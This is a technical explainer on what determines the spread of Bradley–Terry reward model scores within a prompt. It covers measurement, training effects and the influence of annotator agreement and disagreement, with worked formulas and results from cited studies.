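# What determines how far apart a Bradley–Terry reward model scores responses to the same prompt

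## What the spread is and how to measure it

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a single number, the score, to a prompt-response pair. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to steer another language model towards responses that people would choose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

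The same reward model may score ten responses to one question within a few tenths of a point of each other, and ten responses to another across a range of five points. Annotators may have agreed more about the second kind of question, or the training data may have included more comparisons of that kind. The training procedure may have widened some gaps between scores and narrowed others, and the model may be rewarding length or formatting. Telling these causes apart requires a fixed unit and a fixed way of measuring the spread, and choosing them takes more care than just computing a standard deviation.

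### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one an annotator chose. Most reward models turn such pairs into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength p > 0 and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, then dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

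P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function. In the usual construction, as Lambert sets it out, a small linear layer on top of the language model reads its internal state at the last token of the response and returns r. Training then minimises the log loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss on a pair is ln 2, or 0.69, when both responses get the same score. It is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

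Both formulas depend only on the gap, r_A − r_B. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt therefore leaves the gaps, the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) states that adding any constant that depends only on the prompt preserves rankings within the prompt, pairwise accuracy and the choice of the best of n responses. Such a constant can change decisions that compare scores across prompts, such as keeping every response above one global threshold. Pairwise training therefore gives no reason to think that a response scoring 7 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another.

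These free offsets are large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated responses, with six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores. For the human ratings of the same responses, the estimated share was −0.01, effectively zero. A single standard deviation over reward scores pooled from many prompts therefore includes the offsets as well as the gaps between responses to the same prompt.

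Gaps have a unit, the log-odds: a gap of g means odds of e^g to 1 that an annotator picks the higher-scoring response.

| Gap | Predicted share choosing the higher-scoring response | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

Increasing the gap between two scores from 0 to 1 raises the predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 50 to 73 percent, while increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only about one percentage point. The model therefore predicts nearly the same choices for prompts with typical gaps of 4 and 6, although an algorithm that uses the raw scores will treat them quite differently. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, but doubling every score changes both, turning a 73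 percent prediction into an 88 percent one.

### From gaps to a spread

A prompt with more than two responses has several score gaps. The spread summarizes them as the standard deviation of the scores over a specified set of responses to that prompt. Its square is the reward variance.

The connection to gaps is exact. Draw two responses independently from the same source, with scores R₁ and R₂, mean μ and variance s². Then

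E[(R₁ − R₂)²] = E[((R₁ − μ) − (R₂ − μ))²] = s² + s² − 0 = 2s²,

because the cross term vanishes when the draws are independent. Reward variance is half the expected squared gap, and the root-mean-square gap is √2, or about 1.41, times the spread. If the scores are roughly normal, the average absolute gap is about 1.13 times the spread. A spread of 1 thus corresponds to typical gaps a little above 1, and to predictions somewhere around 75 percent.

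Suppose four responses have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. Their mean is 0.5, the deviations from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −2.0, and the squared deviations sum to 6.5. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 2.17, and its square root gives a spread of 1.47. The six gaps between pairs of scores give the same variance. They are 1, 1.5, 3.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2, and their squares sum to 26, which averages 4.33, and half of that is 2.17. For the largest gap, 3.5, the model predicts that 97 percent of annotators would choose the top response over the bottom one. For the smallest, 0.5, it predicts that 62 percent would choose the higher-scored of the two middle responses. The spread of 1.47 doesn't show how uneven the gaps are. Much of it comes from the lowest-scored response, and the other three have a spread of 0.76.

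Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would have given a variance of 1.62 and a spread of 1.27. Software packages differ in which divisor they use by default, and the choice matters when there are few responses.

### Whose responses, and how many

The phrase "a stated set of responses" in the definition matters because the same reward model can produce almost any spread on the same prompt, depending on which responses it scores.

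The largest choice in measuring spread is the policy, the language model that writes the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the expected squared deviation of the score from its mean when a given policy responds to a given prompt, so it depends on both the reward model and the policy. A reward model can score good responses ten points above terrible ones and still show almost no spread on a policy that never writes the terrible ones.

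Their measurements support this. They sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts from each of several small policies, scored them with four public reward models, and rescaled each reward model's 5,000 scores for each policy to a standard deviation of 1. In the results, "SFT" marks a base model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and "Instruct" marks the developer's own instruction-tuned release. The average reward variance within a prompt was as follows.

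| Reward model | Pythia-1B SFT | Llama-3.2-1B SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 0.500 | 0.261 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 0.562 | 0.323 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 0.600 | 0.299 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.644 | 0.336 |

Every reward model's scores show about half as much variance on the Instruct policy as on the SFT version of the same base model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama policies follow the same pattern, with variances of 0.397 to 0.552 for SFT and 0.249 to 0.320 for Instruct. A likely reason is that a heavily tuned model writes more uniform answers. These figures measure how much of the score variation under each policy lies within prompts. They do not give the ratio of the raw spreads, because the rescaling used a different standard deviation for each policy.

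The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which sharpens the policy's distribution over next tokens when it is low and flattens it when it is high. At temperature 0 the policy returns the same response every time, so the spread is zero whatever the reward model. Razin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with a cap of 512 tokens. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew their reference responses at temperature 0.7, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. Spreads from these two set-ups would not be comparable even with the same policy and reward model. The sensible setting is the one the policy will run at when the scores are used.

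Then there is the number of samples. For roughly normal scores, the estimated variance times (n − 1) and divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its relative error is therefore √(2/(n − 1)), and taking a square root halves a small relative error, so that

relative standard error of the spread ≈ 1 / √(2(n − 1)).

| Responses per prompt | Relative standard error of the spread |
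| --- | --- |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 16 | 18% |
| 32 | 13% |
| 64 | 9% |

Comparing the spreads of two prompts is less reliable than estimating one, because both estimates carry error. With eight responses each, two prompts with identical true spreads will have estimates that differ by a factor of more than 2.2 about one time in twenty. With 64 each, that factor is about 1.3. Heavy tails, such as an occasional disastrous response, raise the error further. At a kurtosis of 6, where the normal distribution has 3, the error in a single prompt's estimate from 64 responses is about 14 percent. Averages over many prompts, such as those in the table by policy, are far more reliable. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts give the mean variance to within about 2 percent if the prompts have similar variances. A ranking of individual prompts from the same data would be mostly noise among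 prompts with similar spreads.

Small samples also bias the measured spread downward when the calculation divides by n, because this shrinks the expected variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which builds rewards from rubric points instead of Bradley–Terry scores, the share of reward variance within prompts rose from 9.2 percent with two responses per prompt to 13.2 with four, 15.7 with eight and 17.3 with 32. If the true share were 17.8 percent, this factor alone would predict 8.9, 13.4, 15.6 and 17.2. The bias therefore seems to explain nearly all of the rise, and dividing by n − 1 instead removes the bias.

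Using the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset avoids the need to sample new ones, but it measures the spread poorly. Two scores per prompt give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the responses usually come from models other than the policy of interest. If the reward model was trained on the same pairs, the score gaps may also be larger than they would be on new pairs.

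A reward model's behaviour on dataset pairs can be a poor guide to its behaviour on sampled responses. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs sampled from a Pythia-2.8B policy and another only on pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. On the policy's own responses, the first model ranked 66.0 percent of pairs correctly and the second 58.7 percent. On UltraFeedback responses, the first ranked 63.0 percent correctly and the second 76.2 percent. Labelled pairs are still needed to check whether a gap of 2 corresponds to 88 percent agreement, since sampled responses come without labels. Sampled responses are the right ones to score when measuring the spread, and 64 per prompt also provide enough data to regress score on length.

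### Putting two reward models on one scale

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by c multiplies the spread by c and the variance by c² but leaves every ranking the same. So if reward model X has an average spread of 0.8 and reward model Y has one of 3.2, the fourfold difference may reflect only scale. If both models were well calibrated, so that score gaps matched the log-odds of real annotators' choices, Y's larger spread would mean that it scores differences people see more consistently. Few reward models are guaranteed to be calibrated in this way. Longer training can stretch every gap and produce overconfidence, where the gaps imply more agreement than held-out annotators show, and reward models trained on ratings do not produce scores in log-odds.

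The remedy is to divide the scores by a standard deviation first. Razin and colleagues used the pooled standard deviation over all prompts and responses. The pooled variance is the sum of the average variance within prompts and the variance of the prompt means. After the division, these two parts sum to 1, so the average reward variance is approximately the within-prompt share of all variation. A value of 0.63 means that about 63 percent of the variation is between responses to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts.

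Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain a reward model's mean score for each prompt, so two models with identical gaps between responses can have different normalised variances if their prompt means vary by different amounts. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models with a small penalty on scores far from zero, which should limit the problem for those models. The problem matters more for ArmoRM, a public reward model trained on ratings, which they used as a stand-in for human judgement. Its normalised variance on the Pythia-2.8B policy was only 0.256, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five reward models trained on its preferences. Training on ratings ties each prompt's mean score to the absolute quality of its responses, so much of the variance in ArmoRM's scores should be between prompts. Its low normalised variance therefore need not mean that it scores responses to the same prompt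 close together.

Dividing scores by the average within-prompt standard deviation avoids the offsets. It sets every reward model's typical spread to 1, so models can no longer be compared on overall spread, but it preserves differences between prompts in how far apart a model scores the responses. Those differences are what matter for explaining why one prompt's scores lie further apart than another's. A researcher who also wants to compare overall spread has to return to log-odds and fit the scale to new human choices.

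### What the spread does in training

Reinforcement learning uses each response's advantage to update the policy. In the simplest case, the advantage is the response's score minus the average score for the prompt, so prompts with a wider spread produce larger advantages and larger updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, in its standard form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, which removes the effect of the spread's size. The four scores in the earlier example would give the same advantages if they were all divided by a hundred.

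Without that division, a narrow spread provably makes the gradient small. The gradient of the expected score for one prompt is the average, over the policy's responses, of the advantage times the direction that makes the response more likely. If all probable responses score about the same, every term is close to zero, however bad those responses are. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the size of a prompt's expected gradient is at most a constant times the spread to the power 2/3, where the constant depends on the response length and the network. Cutting the spread to an eighth therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient of a whole batch, but prompts with a narrow spread still contribute a negligible share of it.

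The 2025 paper extends the result from one gradient to the course of training. Razin and colleagues prove that a small initial gradient does not grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the variance, which keeps the policy's parameters from moving far. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold cut in variance doubles this minimum. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and the "ground truth" reward that the score is supposed to approximate.

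Two further theorems cover a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable parameter. The first shows that a reward model that ranks all responses perfectly can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while another that ranks almost all of them wrongly improves it quickly. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can still give the probable responses nearly equal scores. The second theorem concerns how well a reward model suits a particular policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score to a single good response y and the same low score to everything else, and a second does the same for a different good response y′. A policy that sometimes produces y and almost never y′ gets a usable spread from the first reward model and practically none from the second. The reverse is true for a policy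 that sometimes produces y′ and almost never y.

These are limits on speed, and a wide spread does not by itself guarantee progress. *MMR1* (2025), on training models that reason over images and text, gives a lower bound for the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, where expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards within GRPO to raise their variance under the initial policy.

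Razin and colleagues trained five reward models in their main experiment on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. Pairs sampled from the Pythia-2.8B policy covered 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the prompts, and UltraFeedback pairs covered the rest. Average reward variance fell from 0.630 at 100 percent to 0.314 at 0 percent. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking but reduced the variance to 0.111. The team then trained the policy against each of the six models. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in the score used for training and at 0.834 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.283 with the ground-truth gain. The perfectly accurate model with low variance did markedly worse than the less accurate models, some of which beat training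 on ArmoRM directly in the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the less accurate models' ground-truth gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

The ground-truth correlation is less robust than the correlation with the training score. It was computed from six reward models, one of them built to have low variance. It fell to 0.409 with a smaller Pythia-1B policy, to 0.391 with a different reward model as ground truth, and to 0.259 when the policy's supervised fine-tuning used the reward models' own training data. The correlation with the training score in these runs was 0.941, 0.887 and 0.662, respectively. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the ground-truth gain better than variance alone in all three runs, though only slightly in the third (0.286 versus 0.259).

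Part of the strong correlation with the training score may also come from the units. Razin and colleagues express the gain in pooled standard deviations, the same unit as the variance. If a policy's score rises by one within-prompt standard deviation, the reported gain is therefore larger under a reward model with a larger within-prompt share, even if the policy learned no faster. The runs with the four public reward models are consistent with this. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on every policy and produced the largest gain in its own score, including under GRPO, where the size of the spread should hardly matter. Ground-truth gains don't have this problem, since all reward models share one unit for a given policy. On ground-truth gains, RM-Gemma-2B never came first in the main runs. The best reward model was GRM-Gemma-2-2B for Pythia-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for Llama-3.2-1B SFT and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B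 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, sometimes by margins within the variation between runs.

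## How annotator agreement sets the gap

The training loss implies a target for every gap. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, and the reward model scores A higher than B by g. A randomly chosen annotator picks A with probability p, so the expected loss on the pair is

L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g).

Its derivative is

L′(g) = −p(1 − σ(g)) + (1 − p)σ(g) = σ(g) − p,

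which is zero when σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives the log-odds of the preference:

g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 when 60 percent of annotators prefer the same response, 1.39 when 80 percent do and 2.94 when 95 percent do. When annotators split evenly, it is lowest at a gap of zero. If every annotator prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

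The loss constrains small gaps more tightly than large ones. Its second derivative at the optimum is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60 percent agreement and 0.05 at 95 percent. On a pair with 95 percent agreement, a gap of 4.00 instead of 2.94 raises the expected loss by only 0.02, while the same overshoot on a pair with 60 percent agreement raises it by 0.12. Two reward models can therefore fit the same data about equally well and still differ considerably in their largest gaps, which contribute most to the spread.

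### Preferences that do not fit one score per response

A trained model reaches these targets only if there are enough labels to estimate p, the model is flexible enough to fit the target gap for each pair, and one score per response can represent the preferences. With one score per response, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 80 percent of annotators prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C, each of those gaps is 1.39, so the gap between A and C must be 2.77, which corresponds to 94 percent of annotators preferring A to C.

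Suppose that 80 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and only 80 percent prefer A to C, and that the data contain each comparison equally often. No set of scores fits all three rates exactly. The best fit matches each response's predicted share of wins to its actual share. For A, this means σ(x) + σ(2x) = 0.8 + 0.8, where x is the gap between A and B and also between B and C, so x = 0.97. The model then predicts 73 percent agreement for those two pairs and 87 percent for A against C. The gap between A and C is twice as large as each of the others, even though all three pairs have the same agreement rate.

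A cycle in annotators' preferences can eliminate the gaps between scores, even when most annotators agree on each pair. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each pair taken alone has a target gap of 0.69, but the best fit to all three pairs gives every response the same score.

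Preference datasets often hold only two responses per prompt, so contradictions of this kind rarely appear during training. They matter when the model scores ten or 64 sampled responses to one prompt, because most of the gaps between their scores follow from additivity rather than from annotators' comparisons.

### Learning agreement from single labels

Many pairs are labeled by just one annotator, and an agreement rate can't be estimated from one label. The model can still learn a rate by pooling similar pairs. For a single label y, equal to 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 otherwise, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap g is σ(g) − y. If the model gives every pair in a group the same gap, the derivatives sum to zero when σ(g) equals the share of ones in the group. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response with a bulleted list and one in paragraphs, each pair has one label,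 and 600 of the labels favor the list. If the model finds no other feature that predicts the choice, it will give each pair a gap of 0.41.

The model would give the same gap if annotators all preferred the list on 600 of the pairs and all preferred paragraphs on the other 400, as long as it couldn't tell from the text which pairs were which. A small gap may therefore mean that annotators disagree, or that they agree for reasons the model hasn't learned. Telling these apart requires several labels on the same pair. If the model memorises individual pairs, it no longer pools their labels with those of similar pairs, and the gap on each memorised pair grows in favour of the response chosen in its one recorded label.

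### Majority votes, soft labels and every annotation

When a pair does have several annotators, developers often keep only the winner of the vote. This changes the target. If each of five annotators independently prefers A with probability 0.7, a majority prefers A with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

The model now learns from labels that favour A 84 percent of the time, and the target gap rises from 0.85 to 1.64.

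| Agreement rate | Target gap | Chance that a majority of five picks the more popular response | Target gap after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 2.79 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99.1% | 4.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 99.9% | 6.76 |

Up to about 80 percent agreement, majority voting roughly doubles every gap, which is hard to distinguish from a change of scale. Above that, it increases gaps by a larger factor. Larger panels also increase gaps more. At 70 percent agreement, the majority of an eleven-annotator panel picks the preferred response 92 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 2.47. A dataset that mixes panel sizes therefore sets different targets for pairs with the same agreement rate.

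Which response wins also depends on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd annotators on a subset of MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. The two groups' majorities preferred opposite responses in 9.2 percent of comparisons. Both groups' labels still ranked six language models in the same order, because the reversals cancelled out. But a reward model trains on the individual comparisons, so the reversals remain in its training data.

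A soft label records the fraction of annotators who preferred a response. If three of four annotators chose A, the label is 0.75, and the loss −0.75 ln σ(g) − 0.25 ln σ(−g) is lowest when the gap g is 1.10. Training on every annotation as a separate example has the same optimum, because the losses for three A labels and one B label add up to four times the soft-label loss. The two methods differ mainly in weighting, since separate examples give a pair judged by five people more weight than a pair judged by three.

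Neither method gives a precise estimate of agreement from a small panel. If 70 percent of annotators would choose A, a panel of four will all choose A about 24 percent of the time. The soft label is then 1, which no finite score gap can match. The model has to correct this by averaging over similar pairs, as it does with single labels.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority labels on four datasets with split votes. Soft labels produced smaller gaps, as the derivation predicts. The paper also tests how well the gaps predict choices on PPE-P, a separate preference benchmark. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the average log loss was 0.66 with soft labels and 0.91 with majority labels. Always predicting 50 percent would have scored 0.69, so the majority-trained model was overconfident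 enough to do worse than a constant guess. Training on HelpSteer2 reversed the order, with 0.73 for soft labels and 0.67 for majority labels. Soft labels set the right target for the training population, but they don't guarantee calibrated gaps on other data.

In that comparison, Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each response, then discarded every pair with an even split. This affects the gaps directly because those pairs have a target gap of zero, so even the model with soft labels never trained on the clearest cases of disagreement.

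### What trained models do with diverging preferences

If annotator agreement sets the gap, a reward model should score two responses close together when annotators split over them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and its 2024 preprint gives the results in detail.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators judged each one, either declaring a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators favoured opposite responses, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39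 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it does not learn from many of the pairs that should have small gaps.

Three of the researchers classified the causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, often assigning more than one cause to a pair.

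| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |

With 50 pairs per dataset, a share of 20 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the ranking of the middle rows is uncertain. It is clearer that most of the disagreement came from taste or from different readings of the prompt, which careful annotators would still disagree about. Errors played a part in only 14 to 24 percent of cases.

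For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues then trained two Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on majority labels and one on all annotations. They scored about 500 held-out pairs per dataset and converted each gap into the predicted probability that an annotator would choose the higher-scoring response. This probability is never below 0.5, even when the annotators preferred the other response. The averages were as follows.

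| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all annotations | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-agreement preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| High-agreement tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
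| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored diverging pairs about as far apart as pairs on which no annotator opposed the majority. The average probabilities were 0.798 and 0.786, which correspond to gaps of about 1.37 and 1.30. Pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses had the largest gaps. Only the pairs that annotators agreed were ties had a clearly lower average probability, 0.663. Some of their remaining gap may be noise, because the measure counts random errors in either direction as distance from 0.5.

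On MultiPref, training on all annotations roughly halved the gaps, leaving high-agreement and diverging pairs nearly equal at 0.669 and 0.663. On HelpSteer2, it reduced the gaps less, and a small difference between the two kinds of pair remained. That difference also appears with majority labels, and it shrinks when both sides had significant preferences.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model's higher-scoring response matched the individual annotations. On MultiPref, the model trained on all annotations matched 64.8 percent of them, almost the same as its average predicted probability of 64.7 percent. The model trained on majority labels matched 66.3 percent, but its average predicted probability was 76.2 percent. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on all annotations matched 67.8 percent and predicted 68.8 percent on average, while the majority-label model matched 68.3 percent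 and predicted 72.5 percent. Training on all annotations therefore brought the average gap close to the average level of agreement and removed most of the overconfidence that majority voting had added.

A model can get the average right without predicting which pairs annotators will disagree on. To give those pairs smaller gaps, it would have to predict disagreement from the text, and it apparently learned little about how to do this. A likely reason is that diverging pairs and high-agreement pairs both tend to contain responses that differ visibly, such as in their level of detail. The model learns the average preference for each such difference and applies it to both kinds of pair. Agreed ties more often contain responses of similar quality, which would explain their smaller gaps. The study did not test this explanation directly.

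The text does contain some information about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, to measure how well the size of the gap identified pairs with significant preferences on both sides. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences about as accurately. A classifier that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 0.648, which is still weak. These models also learned from ties and graded judgements, so the improvement doesn't come from the extra output alone.

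### Giving disagreement its own parameter

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from assuming that each response has a fixed score and that an annotator sees this score plus random noise, drawn afresh on each occasion. The noise comes from a standard Gumbel distribution, with the same width for every response. Because the width is fixed, as Fang and colleagues point out, the only way to represent disagreement is to shrink the gap. A pair of nearly identical answers gets a gap of zero, and so does a pair of very different answers that divides the public evenly.

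A Gaussian reward model lets the width vary. It gives each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large difference in mean scores can now go with low agreement, provided the standard deviations are large as well.

Preferences alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations. The formula gives 76 percent when the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, and also when the means differ by 10 and both standard deviations are 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number never changes a prediction. The argument extends to a different multiplier for every prompt, because annotators compare responses only within a prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine how widely the mean scores are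 spread on one prompt relative to another. The network's architecture and training determine which values it learns, but a wide spread of means in such a model is not by itself evidence of strong annotator agreement.

Keeping the logistic function removes the exact symmetry but not the problem. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, draw each score from a normal distribution and average the Bradley–Terry probability over the draws. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a standard approximation to this average:

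P(A over B) ≈ σ((r_A − r_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²))).

With a mean gap of 2 and standard deviations of 2, the denominator is 2.04 and the prediction is 73 percent, the same as for an ordinary Bradley–Terry gap of 0.98. Anyone who reads the gaps between such a model's mean scores as log-odds without first dividing by the denominator will overestimate agreement.

Sun and colleagues tested their model by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Its reported uncertainty rose as the share approached one half and fell beyond it. However, they measured uncertainty as the overlap between score distributions, which increases when the means move closer together as well as when the variances grow. Reversing up to half the labels would also bring an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's scores closer together. If the original labels were unanimous, reversing 10 percent of them would lower the target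 gap to 2.20, 30 percent to 0.85, and half to zero. The experiment shows that the model responds to inconsistent labels, but not how much of the response came through the variance.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels on single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that q = Φ(z), then

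s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Two thresholds are enough to find a response's mean and standard deviation, because these are its only two unknowns. With thresholds of −1 and +1, for example, a response that passes the lower one 84 percent of the time and the higher one 16 percent of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes them 69 and 31 percent of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

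In the experiments on real preference data, the anchors came from other models instead of people. One version used scores from Skywork, a strong public reward model, and two others used DeepSeek language models as judges. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with the Skywork anchors reached 82.9 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The Gaussian model without anchors reached 78.3 percent, and the Bradley–Terry model with soft labels reached 72.6 percent. On HelpSteer2 the differences were small. The three anchored versions scored between 87.6 and 88.8 percent, the plain Gaussian model 88.2 percent and Bradley–Terry 87.1 percent.

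The anchors may have helped partly by passing on knowledge from better scorers. Skywork by itself gets 93.1 percent on RewardBench, and none of the baselines learned from its scores. Better labels can't be the whole explanation, since the version using the weaker DeepSeek judge reached 83.1 percent after training on MultiPref, slightly above that judge's own 81.7. It is also difficult to read the learned standard deviation as human disagreement, because a single automatic scorer placed each response relative to the thresholds. The anchors therefore record how predictable that scorer's verdict is, not how much people differ. The proof guarantees a unique pair of numbers if the anchor labels come from the same distribution of opinions as the preferences, but these labels do not.

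### Two groups behind one gap

Even a well-identified mean and variance can misdescribe a population that consists of opposing groups. Suppose that 70 percent of people have a gap of +3 between A and B, and 30 percent have a gap of −3. Each person is quite consistent and makes the choice typical of their group about 95 percent of the time. A randomly chosen person picks A with probability

0.7 × σ(3) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.681,

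and the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.681 / 0.319) = 0.76.

The combined gap of 0.76 is smaller than the average of the individual gaps, which are 3 for 70% of people and −3 for the other 30%, giving 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. If the individual gaps were 10 and −10 instead, the combined gap would rise only to about 0.85. That is the log-odds of a 70–30 split, and stronger preferences couldn't raise the gap beyond it. The combined gap can therefore be small even when the choice matters a great deal to both groups.

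Mixed groups also break additivity, even if every individual satisfies it. If the first group places a response C 3 below B and the second group places it 3 above B, the combined gap between B and C is again 0.76. Additivity then requires a gap of 1.52 between A and C, but the actual choices give 0.84 because the split between the groups limits the gap. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three comparisons can only approximate the three gaps, as in the earlier example with three responses.

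With one label per person, this population produces the same data on A and B as one in which everybody has a gap of 0.76. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations. If the two answers were independent, 91 percent of the divided population would choose the same response both times, compared with 57 percent of the uniform one. Most preference datasets don't include repeated questions, but records of which annotator made which choices can also help distinguish the populations if the same people judge many related pairs.

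PRISM is designed to recover the groups from the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argue that a single score approximates an average annotator who may not represent any real group. Their model has several scoring heads, each with its own mean and variance, and a router that weights the heads according to the prompt and any added context. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, PRISM averaged 79.1 percent accuracy on HelpSteer2's separate quality attributes, against 76.3 percent for a single Bradley–Terry score. On RPR, a dataset in which the preferred response changes with the criterion, PRISM reached 83.2 percent and the single score 65.9 percent.

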